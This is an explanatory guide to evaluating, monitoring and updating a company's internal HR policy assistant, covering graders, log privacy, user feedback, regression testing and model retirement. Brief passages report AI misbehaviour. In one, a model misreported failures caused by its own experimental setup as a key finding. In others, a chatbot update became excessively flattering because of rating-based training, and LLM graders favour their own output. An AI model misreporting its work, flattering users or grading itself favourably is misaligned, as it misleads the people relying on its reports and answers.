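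Physicians had not finished their blinded review when Ansari and colleagues reported these results, so the results don't show whose rankings were most accurate. Ranking eight medical answers is also a different task from checking one reply against a leave policy. But Panickssery and colleagues (2024), whom Ansari and colleagues cite, showed that models can also recognise and favour their own output in general tasks such as summarising news.

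Two studies found much less bias in narrower tasks. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models judge sets of story constraints picked from a shared pool, which left no writing style to recognise. Without labels, the models showed no self-preference. With labels, they rated sets labelled with their own name higher and the rest lower, regardless of who had made the selection. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, asked four models to accept or reject corrections to their own drafts, and used a conventional program to determine which corrections were valid. They found little or no bias.

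These results favour giving a grader a narrow question with an outside standard. Asking "Does this answer contradict the attached policy or leave out a condition in it?" is much safer than asking "How good is this answer?" It also makes sense to use a grader from a different provider than the assistant's model. A second model from the same provider may not be different enough, since Ansari and colleagues found a bias of 1.27 places within model families, though that average includes each model's ranking of itself.

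Several graders from different providers are better than one, but they can still make the same mistake. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that models favour other models that behave like them, and Payzun and colleagues warn of an "agreement illusion" when graders share blind spots. They advise sending strong disagreements to an expert instead of averaging them. At the invented company, the personnel reviewer would have good reason to read a parental leave answer on which two graders disagreed.

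### Grouping conversations by topic

Topic clustering software compares the meanings of conversations, as in retrieval, and groups similar ones, so nobody has to name the topics in advance. A language model can then read a few conversations from each group and suggest a name for the topic. Clustering might show the invented company that 400 people asked about parking this month, although the assistant has no parking policy to draw on.

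Clusters describe what people asked about, so a group named "parental leave" will contain both right and wrong answers. To sort failures, the software needs to start from answers already known to be wrong. *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (2025) has a model compare each wrong answer with the correct one and explain what went wrong. The model then groups the explanations into types, with a description, a count and a list of cases for each. The list of cases is the most useful part, because a reviewer can open ten of them and see whether they belong together.

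This check is necessary because models can apply a category too often or misread what they find. In *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding*, the model assigned several labels more often than expected from the human-checked sample. It repeatedly mistook passages that discussed a criterion for passages that applied it. A model could make the same mistake with a leave assistant's logs, for instance when an employee writes that a colleague got the wrong answer last week.

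*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a more worrying mistake, from tests of models on the everyday work of the research group Epoch AI. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment with an output limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A model analysing the invented company's logs could similarly mistake a logging fault for a fault in the assistant.

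Clustering also hides small groups of similar conversations. For example, three salary disclosures a month will usually go unnoticed in a large cluster about pay. The reviewers should read about 20 conversations from each large cluster and another 20 that fit no cluster, and rely on alerts for the rare serious cases.

### Limits on reading staff conversations

Employees ask an HR assistant about pregnancy, depression, debt and how to complain about their manager. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation requires an employer to have a lawful basis for reading these conversations, to tell staff how it will use them, and to keep no more than it needs. Health details require an additional legal basis. Consent is a weak basis at work because employees may not feel free to refuse. The privacy officer should assess the risks before the first review. Staff can ask to see what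 the company holds about them.

In Germany, works councils, the elected bodies that represent employees, have a say over any technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. A log that includes names almost certainly qualifies, even if the employer does not intend to monitor anyone. Before launch, the company should bring the council a specific proposal that states who reads the conversations, for what purpose and for how long, and rules out their use in appraisals. An exception for serious misuse is reasonable if the agreement says who may invoke it.

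The personnel reviewer knows the rules on parental leave but may also help decide whose contract the company renews. Log review should therefore go to someone who handles no individual cases, or who at least never sees the names.

Keeping logs longer makes old faults easier to investigate but a leak more damaging. If the company keeps full text for 90 days, it holds about 90,000 conversations; if it keeps a year's worth, it holds about 360,000. The legal minimum for high-risk systems doesn't cover the policy assistant, so 90 days may be a fair starting point, after which the company would keep only verdicts and counts. An employee who was wrongly told in March that leave carries over may not find out until January, after the conversation has been deleted. A button that lets employees save a copy of an answer would help in such cases without requiring the company to keep everyone's questions.

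Deletion has to reach every copy, including backups and the spreadsheets that reviewers make. The provider may also hold a copy. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, all users of that model had to accept that Anthropic would keep prompts and outputs for 30 days.

A court can override a deletion schedule. In 2025, a US court hearing copyright claims against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. An employer that expects a lawsuit must also stop deleting anything that may be relevant, and a log may become the employee's best evidence of what the assistant said. Public bodies must also consider freedom-of-information requests. In 2025, such a request made public the British technology secretary's questions to ChatGPT. Exemptions usually protect personal details, but someone must find and remove those details before the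 logs are released.

Some staff will stop asking sensitive questions if they know their logs may be reviewed. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that some outside evaluators withheld their own test prompts from the model because of the 30-day rule. They were protecting valuable test questions, but an employee with a question about addiction treatment has more reason to hold back. The company's performance figures could improve as a result, since sensitive questions are often the hard ones. The owner should check whether such questions become rarer after the company announces log reviews, and should keep a phone line where staff can talk to a person without leaving a transcript.

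### Redaction, aggregation and restricted access

Redaction removes names, staff numbers and similar details before anyone reads the text. It is the natural choice for routine review, but software misses some identifying details, such as "I'm the only wheelchair user in the Leeds office", which no list of names will catch. Redaction can also remove too much. A reviewer may need the employee's start date and weekly hours to tell whether an answer about leave was right, so it is better to replace a start date with "four years' service" than to black it out.

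Aggregation replaces conversations with counts, such as the number of questions on each topic. These counts give the owner, the committee and the works council most of what they need. The company should suppress any group smaller than, say, ten people to prevent guesswork about individuals. But nobody can tell from a count why an answer was wrong, and suppression would also hide the three salary disclosures.

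Restricted access keeps the full text but lets only a few people open it. Investigators need the full text for serious incidents because a missing detail could matter. But this approach depends on those few people behaving well, and their number tends to grow as colleagues ask for exceptions.

The invented company can combine the methods. Its reviewers see redacted conversations, everyone else sees only counts, and the information security manager can open an original after writing down the reason. The system logs each opening, and the privacy officer reads that log every month and asks questions if, for example, someone has opened 40 conversations about pregnancy in an afternoon.

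## Collecting user feedback and turning it into fixes

The invented company's reviewers take much of their targeted sample from complaints, but most employees won't complain, even when every answer has a feedback button under it. Some of those who do press the button are unhappy with an answer that was correct.

### How often people respond

Google gives its developers thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in an internal programming assistant. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, analysed nine weeks of use by 372 developers and found ratings on 0.6% of exchanges and in 2% of conversations. Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *UXBench*, counted 65 dislikes in 40,000 sessions with a large Chinese assistant, or 0.16%. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) cites a higher figure of 1–3%, but this is a share of users, each of whom may have had many conversations.

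People give feedback far more often when asked. In *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026), 11 participants agreed to give feedback after each completed analysis and sent 96 reports for 111 conversations, or 86%. They were recruited for a small trial, so the response rate across a whole workforce would probably be lower. In *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025), a survey sent after a public-sector trial had a 29% response rate.

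### What a thumbs-down count hides

Suppose employees of the invented company give a thumbs-down to 2% of the 900 conversations that contain a wrong answer and to 0.2% of the 29,100 that don't. Only 18 of the roughly 76 complaints would then concern real errors, and 882 errors would go unreported.

The complaint count is also a poor way to detect a rise in errors. If the error rate doubled to 6%, complaints would rise only from 76 to about 92 a month, because most complaints aren't about errors. Chance alone often moves a count of this size by about nine, so the owner could easily miss the change. The owner still needs the random sample to find unreported errors.

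Thumbs-up ratings are not reassuring either. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that about three-quarters of the ratings users gave Anthropic's Claude in October and November 2024 were positive, but it warns that people who rate answers are a self-selected group.

### Comparing the channels

| Channel | Best for | Main weakness | First reader in the invented company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | Finding conversations worth reading | Gives no reason | Personnel or IT reviewer |
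| Reason menu | Sending a complaint to the right person | Misses problems not on the list | Personnel or IT reviewer |
| Free text | Explaining what was wrong | Few people write, and some include private details | Personnel or IT reviewer |
| Support ticket | Errors that come to light weeks later | Often doesn't mention the assistant | Benefits officer or service desk |
| Interview | Misunderstandings that users have not noticed | Takes about an hour per person | Owner |
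| Staff representative | Colleagues who would never fill in a form | Enthusiasts tend to volunteer | Owner |
| Behaviour, such as rephrasing or giving up | People who do not complain | Has several possible explanations | Lead builder |

Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) worked with eBay on the most detailed study of the first three channels, *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*. They inspected 40 popular products with generative AI features and found that eight had no way to give feedback on those features. They then asked 24 eBay specialists to assess some of the feedback tools and tested their own prototype with 13 eBay users.

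Users readily chose the thumbs for an unhelpful answer. But some who had to report something serious, such as a harmful answer, looked for a reporting option or customer support instead, because they assumed the thumbs only recorded a vote. An employee who has just seen a colleague's salary might assume the same, so the invented company should label the buttons "Give feedback", which many test users understood to mean that they could add details. It should also add salary disclosures to the reason menu and send those reports straight to the duty IT manager.

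The test users found eight reasons manageable. The company's menu could offer "Doesn't match the policy", "Wrong for my situation", "Out of date", "Didn't answer my question", "Showed someone else's information", "Rude or unfair", "I disagree with the policy" and "Other". Including "I disagree with the policy" would spare reviewers some of the 58 unjustified complaints. Most test users did not realise they could choose more than one reason, so the form should tell them. When the text box asked for "any other feedback", some users thought it was only for problems missing from the menu. Asking "What did you expect instead?" would get more useful replies.

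Support tickets arrive late, but they include the user's name and often a consequence, such as a rejected leave request. Adding "Did you ask the assistant first?" to the ticket form would link tickets to use of the assistant. Interviews reveal things that forms miss. In one test of a voice system for cars, the developers considered a response a bug because it only roughly matched the request, but the user was delighted with it.

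User behaviour provides the most data. In the 40,000 sessions with 65 dislikes, *UXBench* found 10,337 repeated questions, 4,773 rephrased ones and 199 complaints typed into the chat, though people may repeat a question for reasons unrelated to the answer. At Google, the tone of a developer's next message gave a usually negative signal for about 8% of exchanges, 13 times as many as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings did. The software's classification of tone matched human judgement 75% of the time, but a third of the conversations had only one message from the developer, so there was no next message to classify. Behaviour can also indicate success. *Text-to-SQL for Enterprise Data Analytics* (2025) reports that users of a company data chatbot pasted code from 33% of sessions into their editor.

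Like the repeat-contact indicator, these signals miss mistakes that the user never noticed. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) used a language model to label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The model found failures in 63% of the conversations, and in 79% of those the user gave no open sign of a problem. Among failed conversations with more than one user message, where people had a chance to object, that share was 50%. When newer models answered a sample of the same questions, they failed much less often, but most of their failures would still have been invisible.

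### Staff representatives

The invented company could recruit 20 representatives from different departments and give each an hour a month. If each rated ten of their own conversations, the company would get 200 ratings, compared with 76 thumbs-downs. Each rating would come with an explanation from someone the owner could phone, though the ratings would not be a random sample. Representatives would also pass on colleagues' informal comments and suggest questions for the reference set.

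They need about half an hour of training on the assistant's typical errors, how to report one, and what not to write down about a colleague's health. The owner should include some people who dislike the assistant, a part-timer, a shift worker and someone who works in a second language. *An Agile Method for Implementing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Tools in Industrial SMEs* (Bourdin, Neumann and colleagues, 2025) describes a French laboratory that picked two employees of different ages and seniority to represent a team of 15. At that ratio the invented company would need more than 500, so its 20 will miss a lot. Replacing half of them each year would help a little.

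### Why findings often lead to no fix

Collecting complaints is easier than acting on them. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) is based on interviews from February to May 2025 with 19 people who build products on existing language models. They included engineers, designers, researchers, data scientists and marketers, at organisations ranging from fewer than five people to more than 500. The research team coded the transcripts by theme and identified ten practices.

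| Practice | Interviewees, out of 19 |
|---|---|
| Trying the product informally ("vibe checks") | 12 |
| Collecting user feedback | 17 |
| Working with subject experts | 15 |
| Running automated tests | 13 |
| Turning vague aims into criteria | 14 |
| Choosing practical measures | 14 |
| Making one-off methods reusable | 11 |
| Agreeing on what to evaluate | 13 |
| Documenting and sharing methods | 6 |
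| Arguing for time and money to evaluate | 10 |

Collecting user feedback was the most common practice, but six interviewees doubted the value of simple ratings. One, who worked on legal research, said an answer could go wrong in several ways and a binary rating could not show which. Some teams added a menu of likely reasons or watched people use the product.

Seventeen interviewees also described what the paper calls the "results-actionability gap", in which a team has findings but can't tell what to change. Sometimes the feedback is a general impression, as when a young Black woman found one team's chatbot "really patronizing". The team took this seriously but did not know whether to change the tone, persona, reply length or order of the conversation. In other cases the finding is precise but has too many possible causes, since the prompt, retrieval, model and their settings all affect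 one another. When one interviewee asked colleagues what they would do if answers scored 0.5 for keeping to the source documents, the best reply was that they would "monitor for trends".

The figure of 17 out of 19 comes from self-reports by people recruited through professional networks, so it is not an estimate for companies in general. The gap is probably narrower for a policy assistant than for, say, a creative writing tool, because a reviewer can compare each answer with a written rule. An action threshold would also have established who had to respond to the score of 0.5, but not what was causing it.

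### Three remedies, tried on one complaint

Suppose an employee asks the example assistant how much annual leave they get. It answers 25 days, which is right for full-time staff, but this employee works part-time and gets 15. They press thumbs-down, choose "Wrong for my situation" and write, "I only work three days a week."

Van der Maden and colleagues first recommend planning the evaluation while designing the system. For each component, the team writes down the most likely failure, how they would notice it and what they could adjust. If the builders had noted that retrieval might return only half of a policy section, they would know to check the retrieved passages first. This works only for failures the team foresaw.

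The second remedy is to keep interpreting findings throughout development, with a shared log, a half-hour weekly meeting and experts who explain why an answer is wrong. This helps most with the leave complaint. The lead builder can learn very little from a note that reads "wrong", but can tell almost exactly where to look from one that reads "right for full-timers, leaves out the part-time rule in the next paragraph".

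The third is to make fixes one change at a time, as the builders already do when testing suspected causes, and to record each effect before keeping or reversing the change. If the lead builder had the system retrieve more passages, rewrote the system prompt and divided the policy differently in one afternoon, nobody would know which change to suspect when another answer got worse. But a fault with two causes may not respond to any single change, and the French laboratory found that several of its wrong answers had more than one cause.

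The remedies would do less for the complaint about a patronising tone, because the team's experts had not noticed the tone and their explanations would not help much. The team would have to ask the woman which sentences bothered her, try one change at a time and let her judge the results. The researchers drew the remedies from successful teams' accounts and related work, and did not test them.

### From complaint to reply

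The French laboratory has about 200 staff, and its assistant answers questions about operating procedures. A "Report Incorrect Answer" button sends the question and answer to an employee with more than 20 years' experience. This expert gives the user the right answer, then checks whether the documents contain it. If it's missing, the laboratory adds it; otherwise the case goes to the developers. Users' comments are reviewed at a weekly meeting.

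Answering the user first makes sense because the employee may need to book leave today and doesn't care how the index works. The invented company can follow the same order:

| Step | Who | Time limit | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm | Automatic message | At once | Thanks the employee and explains that a person will read the conversation |
| Check and answer | Personnel reviewer | 1 working day | Sends the right figure, 15 days, and notes the missing rule |
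| Diagnose | Lead builder | 2 working days | Finds that the software had split the section and retrieved only the full-time half |
| Fix | Contract builder | 5 working days | Keeps the whole section in one passage |
| Add test cases | Personnel reviewer | Before release | Writes similar questions with agreed answers |
| Close | Personnel reviewer | 1 working day after release | Tells the employee what changed |

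If the diagnosis is late, the assistant declines questions about part-time leave until the fix is live. Because reviewers see only redacted conversations, the software has to deliver the reply without revealing who asked.

The complaint also means other part-timers may have received the same answer. The lead builder can search the log for similar questions, and the software can send a correction to the employees who asked them, most of whom won't have known that anything was wrong.

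Checking 76 complaints at two minutes each takes about two and a half hours a month. If writing diagnosis notes and a personal reply takes another eight minutes for each of the 18 real errors, the total is about five hours, which fits within the time the reviewers have left after checking the random sample. Frik and colleagues found that some users doubted anyone would read their feedback or fix the problem. A prompt reply with the correct number of days would do more to change their minds than a thank-you message.

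### Turning complaints into test cases

A fixed fault can come back, so the question that revealed it belongs in the reference set. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (Lee and Kahng, 2026) reports interviews with five practitioners, whose tests were often informal lists and who judged most changes by gut feeling. One said that people could review the outputs only about once a month.

Lee and Kahng built a tool that starts with a single failure. The user explains why the answer is wrong, and the tool generates three similar cases to test whether the explanation also applies to them. It then suggests a change to the prompt, reruns every saved case, and shows the old and new answers side by side.

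For the leave complaint, the reviewer would save the original question, which did not mention working hours. An acceptable answer either asks about working hours or gives both the full-time figure and the part-time rule. The similar cases could be an employee who works four days a week, one who cuts their hours in July, and one who works full time, for whom the answer must remain 25.

Sixteen students in South Korea tried the tool on a different task, writing instructions for a model that moderates online comments. They had up to ten minutes with the full tool and ten with a plain version. With the full tool, they built larger test sets (14.2 cases on average, compared with 7.9), and a larger share of the cases exposed a failure (about 52%, compared with 27%). The instructions they wrote with it also better matched their own judgements of 20 other comments, with an F1 score of 0.69 compared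 with 0.56. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed problems and false alarms.

The larger test sets are unsurprising because the tool wrote many of the cases. The better match is more impressive, although it comes from a short exercise with right-or-wrong judgements. A simulation suggests that the explanation and the similar cases help. One round of changes raised accuracy from 40% to 50% with them and to 43% without them.

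One student pointed out that the test set would keep growing. If the invented company saved four cases for each of the 18 errors reported each month, it would add more than 850 cases a year, many of them nearly identical. The company should instead save four cases per fault and record which policy section each answer depends on, so that someone can update the answers when the policy changes.

Some complaints should not become test cases. For example, someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan has not found an error in the recipe. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026), a model classified only 47.9% of corrections from real conversations as ones that should apply to everyone who asks the same question.

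They also found that feedback helps models repair answers. When the researchers planted errors in good answers, a large model fixed 95.6% of them with feedback and 86.3% without, while a small model fixed 77.9% with feedback and 42.7% without. But when the large model had fixed an error only with feedback, an automated grader preferred the corrected answer just 54.6% of the time. The builders should therefore check a fix against the reviewer's agreed answer and not rely on an automated grader to pick the better version.

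A fix can also make other answers worse. When the French laboratory told its assistant to use only the supplied documents, results improved overall, but the assistant now answered "I don't know" to three questions it had previously answered correctly. This is a good reason to rerun the whole reference set before releasing a fix.

### What users can fairly be asked to do, and who is not heard

When employees report an answer that looks wrong, the company can ask what they expected, if they have a moment. It should not ask them to check each answer against the policy or work out whether the fault lies in the prompt or the index. If an employee books leave in good faith because of a wrong answer, the company should resolve the consequences without blaming the employee. Otherwise, the next person to discover such a mistake may not report it.

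The company doesn't hear from employees who believed a wrong answer, gave up, or worry that a complaint about sick pay will reach their manager. Some employees can't easily find the feedback button. Frik and colleagues found products that accepted feedback on the web but not on a phone, which would exclude many facilities staff in the invented company. The specialists in their study also found feedback forms with accessibility barriers.

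The owner should compare each department's share of complaints with its share of conversations. If facilities staff have 10% of the conversations but make 1% of the complaints, they probably aren't reporting their problems, although the assistant might be serving them unusually well. To find out, the owner can ask their representative or spend an hour with a few of them on a night shift.

### When to refuse a popular request

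In 2025, OpenAI reported that an update to its GPT-4o model had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. One cause it identified was a training signal based partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to like agreement, so the ratings had favored agreeable answers.

The invented company could make the same mistake on a smaller scale. Many of the 58 thumbs-downs for correct answers may come from employees who didn't like hearing that their leave does not carry over. If the builders adjust the assistant until these complaints stop, it may start to say that leave "can sometimes" carry over, and some employees will lose days as a result. The complaints should go to the personnel policy officer, who can reconsider the rule. The assistant should keep stating the rule plainly unless it changes.

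The owner should also refuse requests that expose other people's information, however many employees make them. A team might want to see everyone's leave balance to plan the summer, but a shared calendar of approved absences would meet that need without revealing how many days each person has left. Requests for shorter answers are harder to judge. The tool can drop its greeting without harm, but if it stopped asking about working hours, it would again give part-timers the wrong answer.

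The priority of a request should depend on the severity of the problem as well as the number of people who report it. For example, one report that someone's salary is visible comes before 50 complaints about tone. The owner can publish a short list of refused requests with the reasons, so that employees know somebody considered them and representatives don't have to raise the same ones every month.

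## Testing, approving and reversing updates

If the builders tell the invented company's assistant to ask about working hours before it answers questions about leave, part-timers get the right figure. But the assistant may also start asking about hours when someone only wants to know which days are public holidays. The company can catch this problem by testing the change before staff see it. It also has to decide how much to test each change, because a corrected phone number and a new language model carry very different risks.

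### Sorting changes by origin and risk

The origin of a change gives the builders a good idea of what it can break. New text in the leave policy mostly affects answers about leave, while a new model can affect any answer. To judge the risk, they also consider whom a mistake would harm, how soon anyone would notice it and whether the company could undo it.

| Origin | Example | Who approves | Evidence | Decision within |
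|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document, correction | New phone number for payroll | Personnel policy officer | Old and new text side by side | 1 hour |
| Document, new rule | Unused leave no longer carries over | Personnel policy officer | Updated test answers, and a search that no longer finds the old rule | 1 working day |
| System prompt, wording | Shorter greeting | Lead builder | All 200 test questions | 1 working day |
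| System prompt, scope | Answering questions about redundancy pay | Owner | All test questions, plus new ones from the personnel reviewer | 3 working days |
| Retrieval | Dividing policies into longer passages | Lead builder | All test questions, with a separate check of the retrieved passages | 2 working days |
| Tool or permission | Reading sickness records | Information security manager | Attempts to open a colleague's records, all of which must fail | 5 working days |
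| Model version | Replacing a model that the provider is retiring | Owner | Repeat runs, a trial on copied traffic and a staged release | 7 weeks |
| Silent provider change | Answers that differ overnight | Nobody can; the lead builder decides how to respond | Nightly run of 40 test questions | Same day |

If the named approver made the change, the deputy decides whether to approve it, so nobody approves their own work. The service desk manager takes the policy officer's place for IT documents.

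Even a change as small as shortening a greeting is worth testing on 200 questions. In April 2026, a one-line instruction to keep replies short made Anthropic's programming assistant worse. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests for every change to that assistant's system prompt and removes lines one at a time to learn what effect each has.

Emergency changes need a shorter process. Suppose the personnel department extends a claim deadline on the afternoon it was due to expire. The policy officer edits the document, the benefits officer checks it, and a builder asks the assistant ten questions about the deadline before releasing the change. The full test runs that night, and the owner reads the record within two working days. DORA, Google's research programme on how teams release software, advises making the ordinary process fast enough for emergencies too. If half of the company's changes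 are treated as emergencies, the ordinary process is probably too slow.

### When a provider retires a model

The company can postpone most changes, but not the retirement of the model its assistant uses. After the retirement date, requests to the old model fail, so the assistant stops working unless its builders have moved it to another model. The minimum notice varies widely between OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic (*Model deprecations*) and AWS (*Model lifecycle*, which covers models launched on Amazon's Bedrock service since 7 September 2026).

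| Provider | Usual minimum notice | Shorter notice |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months for specialised variants; as little as 2 weeks for previews |
| Anthropic | 60 days | None stated for publicly released models |
| Microsoft | 60 days | 30 days for previews |
| AWS | 6 months for most models | 45 days for the rest |

OpenAI and Microsoft can both give less notice of a model's retirement when safety, security or compliance requires it. Notice can also be shorter than a customer expects when no such reason is on record. OpenAI announced on 14 October 2026 that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, and a user on its community forum complained that this came "without required notice". A company that rents a model through a cloud service should also check that service's retirement dates, since some services set a different schedule from the model's maker.

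Microsoft automatically replaces retiring models on many of its deployments. Customers can choose to upgrade when a new default version appears, to upgrade only at retirement, or never to upgrade, in which case the assistant stops working on the retirement date. Staff would report an outage within minutes, but they might not notice for months that an untested model gives worse answers about leave. The invented company should therefore turn automatic upgrades off, provided that someone reads the retirement notices.

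With 60 days' notice, the company could spend two weeks testing the replacement, two adjusting the system prompt, one running the replacement on copied traffic and two releasing it in stages. That leaves about eleven days in which the company can still return to the old model. Microsoft advises customers to begin testing as soon as it labels a model "legacy" or "deprecated", which may be well before the formal notice.

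Providers retire testing tools as well. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for its hosted evaluation tools and its service for storing reusable prompts. The deploying company should keep its reference set, prompts and past results in its own files so that it still has its test history if a provider retires a tool.

### Contracts, tests and gates

Chishti and colleagues propose a framework for deployers to decide whether an updated model is acceptable. The deployer first writes a "production contract", which sets measurable requirements for the assistant's behaviour. It then groups its test questions by the kind of harm a failure would cause, runs each question several times and calculates a result for each group. A "compatibility gate" compares those results with the contract. If any group falls short, the deployer holds the update while people review it. The reviewers may rewrite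 the prompt, change the workflow or switch to a backup before testing again.

Their example is a coding assistant. The contract might require more than 95% of database tasks to pass their tests, all structured output to follow the required format, and no security violations. This contract would stop an update that introduced a security fault, even if better formatting kept the average score high enough to hide it.

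The researchers tried the method on seven Claude models, using 25 prompts, each run three to five times. The prompts covered login functions, checks on user input, and structured output. Login and database functions stayed fairly stable across models, while structured output varied more. One model wrote JavaScript when prompted for Python, and another wrapped its output in extra information that the receiving program would not be set up to handle.

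This was a small exploratory trial, and the researchers entered the prompts by hand through Claude's website, where they could not see exact version identifiers. Most of the comparisons were between models with different names, which a deployer would expect to behave differently. The best hint of a silent change was a database function that passed every test with Sonnet 4 one day and failed one the next, but this could have been chance, since some prompts passed in one run and failed in another anyway. Chishti and colleagues set their thresholds by intuition and leave open how many runs are enough and how to tell whether a set of prompts covers what matters. The trial shows that grouped tests can reveal faults an average would hide, but nobody has yet shown that such a gate protects users of a working product.

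Contracts should cover the form of an answer as well as its content. Chishti and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Chen, Zaharia and Zou in which the share of GPT-4's code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10% in three months. Much of the fall came from formatting marks that the later version added around its code. A policy assistant could fail similarly if a new model stopped linking to the policy it cites.

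### A higher total with worse leave answers

Suppose the invented company's provider is retiring the model, so the builders test the replacement on the 200 questions in the reference set. The old model passes 184 (92%) and the new one 188 (94%). Both score below the assistant's 97% in daily use because the set contains many questions that have caused trouble before.

| Category | Questions | Contract | Old model | New model | Fixed | Newly broken |
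|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave entitlement | 30 | At least 28 | 29 | 23 | 0 | 6 |
| Other personnel policy | 80 | At least 72 | 72 | 78 | 8 | 2 |
| IT help | 50 | At least 45 | 45 | 49 | 5 | 1 |
| Private records | 20 | All 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Handover to a person | 20 | At least 18 | 18 | 18 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 200 | | 184 | 188 | 14 | 10 |

The gain of four questions is weak evidence that the new model is better. An exact paired test uses only the 24 questions whose result changed. If the two models were equally good, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as the observed 14 to 10 would occur about 54% of the time (p ≈ 0.54).

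The fall in leave entitlement is harder to dismiss, but by the usual standards of research it does not prove that the new model is worse at leave questions. Six answers changed, all for the worse. If each change were equally likely to be for better or worse, all six would go the same way only about 3% of the time (2 × ½⁶ ≈ 0.03). But the builders looked at five categories, which made it more likely that at least one would show an alarming result by chance. A simple correction multiplies the figure by five, which gives about 0.16.

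The team can hold the update without further proof, because the contract requires 28 correct leave answers and the new model gave 23. The personnel reviewer can read the six answers that the update broke in about 15 minutes, and will learn more from them than from further calculation. If they all give part-timers the full-time figure, the builders have a fault to fix. If an answer is correct but the automated grader did not recognise its wording, the builders should fix the grader.

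*ESCROW*, which a Canadian bank uses to maintain agents that check mortgage documents, applies a similar rule automatically. A language model proposes new instructions for the agents, and the system rejects any version that makes a category of cases noticeably worse, however much the total improves. By default, a category may lose up to 5% of its earlier pass rate, to allow for chance. On the 30 leave questions, an update with 28 correct answers would pass and one with 27 would fail. The company should allow no loss on private records, since one failure could reveal a colleague's salary.

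Candidates must meet a minimum pass rate based on the version in place when the maintenance run began, not on the previous candidate. Otherwise small losses could accumulate, and ten successive losses of 5% would leave about 60% of the original pass rate. In one run, the rule rejected four of nine candidates because each had dropped in one category despite a good total.

On 210 test cases, the updated agents passed 80%, compared with 71% for the best rival method and 60% for instructions that experts had edited by hand. A case counted as passed if at least one of three attempts succeeded. This raises the scores of all the methods and would overstate the performance of a leave assistant, whose users mostly ask once. The figures also reflect the whole system, not the category rule alone. In a smaller comparison, the final pass rate was 76.2% with the 5% tolerance, 74.8% with no tolerance and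 74.3% with the rule effectively switched off, differences small enough to be due to chance. The rule is useful mainly for stopping updates that improve results for one group of users but worsen them for another.

*ESCROW* provides stronger evidence for retesting old fixes. It compared the full system with a version that kept no record of earlier solved cases, over four rounds of updates, each based on 15 days of feedback. The pass rate on past cases fell from 85.7% to 70% without the record but stayed near 84% with it. Both versions learned from new cases about equally well. This supports adding each repaired complaint to the reference set and keeping it there.

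### Running each question more than once

The assistant's answers vary, so a single test run can be misleading. If it gets a leave question right 90% of the time, it will get it right five times in a row only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). The invented company could run each question five times and require five correct answers for questions about leave entitlement and private records. Four may be enough for a question about resetting a headset.

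Suppose the builders run all 30 leave questions five times on each model. Four of the six broken questions fail every time on the new model and never on the old one. The other two fail on some runs but not others with both models. The team now has four regressions to fix and two unreliable answers it had not known about. Five runs of 30 questions provide less evidence than 150 separate questions would, because the assistant tends to repeat its mistakes on the same questions. Repeated runs measure how consistent the answers are, but the team needs new questions to test other situations.

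Builders used to reduce variation by lowering the "temperature", a setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of each word. Builders can no longer change this setting on Anthropic's newest models, and the company removed it from the October 2026 version of its interface. Builders who use those models have to measure the variation instead.

Repeat runs take little staff time if software does most of the marking. Five runs of 200 questions on two models produce 2,000 answers, which would take a reviewer 67 hours to read at two minutes each. Reading one answer for each of the 24 questions whose result changed takes 48 minutes. Reviewers should also read a few answers to questions whose result did not change, in case the software misses the same fault in both models.

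### Copied traffic and staged release

Even a good reference set contains only the questions someone thought to include. In a shadow test, the new version answers copies of real questions. The system logs those answers, but employees see only the old version's replies. OpenAI similarly advises customers to send representative requests to both models and compare the outputs, speed and cost before switching.

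The invented company could run a copy of one day's traffic, about 1,000 conversations, through the updated version. Software picks out the conversations in which the two versions disagree on a number, a date or whether to hand over to a person, and the reviewers read 60 of them in two hours. Before the trial, the builders must disconnect the updated version from any tool that changes records. Otherwise both versions could act on the same request, and an employee who books one day off could lose two. The privacy officer also has to check that the company's agreement with staff allows it to send their questions to a second model, especially if another provider runs it.

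Shadow tests work best on the first message of a conversation. Employees see only the old version's answers and reply to those, so the new version is soon being tested on a conversation it would not have produced. The test also can't show whether an employee would have understood the new answer.

A staged release fills some of this gap by giving the new version to a few people first. The company might start with 5% of employees for a week, move to 25% for another week and then include everyone. It should pick the 200 employees for the first stage at random, because volunteers from the IT department would ask different questions. Each person should stay on one version, so nobody gets different answers about the same leave.

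In the first week, about 350 conversations would go to the new version. If a fault gives 1% of users a harmful answer, three or four people would receive it instead of 70. But 350 conversations are too few to reveal moderate faults reliably. If reviewers read 100 of them, they would expect three wrong answers at the usual error rate and six if the rate had doubled, and either number could easily occur by chance. A salary disclosure that happens once in 10,000 conversations would probably not appear at all. The first stage limits the harm from faults that testing missed, but it cannot replace the permission tests before release.

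### Rolling back

A rollback returns the assistant to the previous working version. That version consists of a model, a system prompt, an index, tool settings and permissions, so the builders need to save them together. If they restore the old prompt but keep the new model, they create a third version that nobody has tested.

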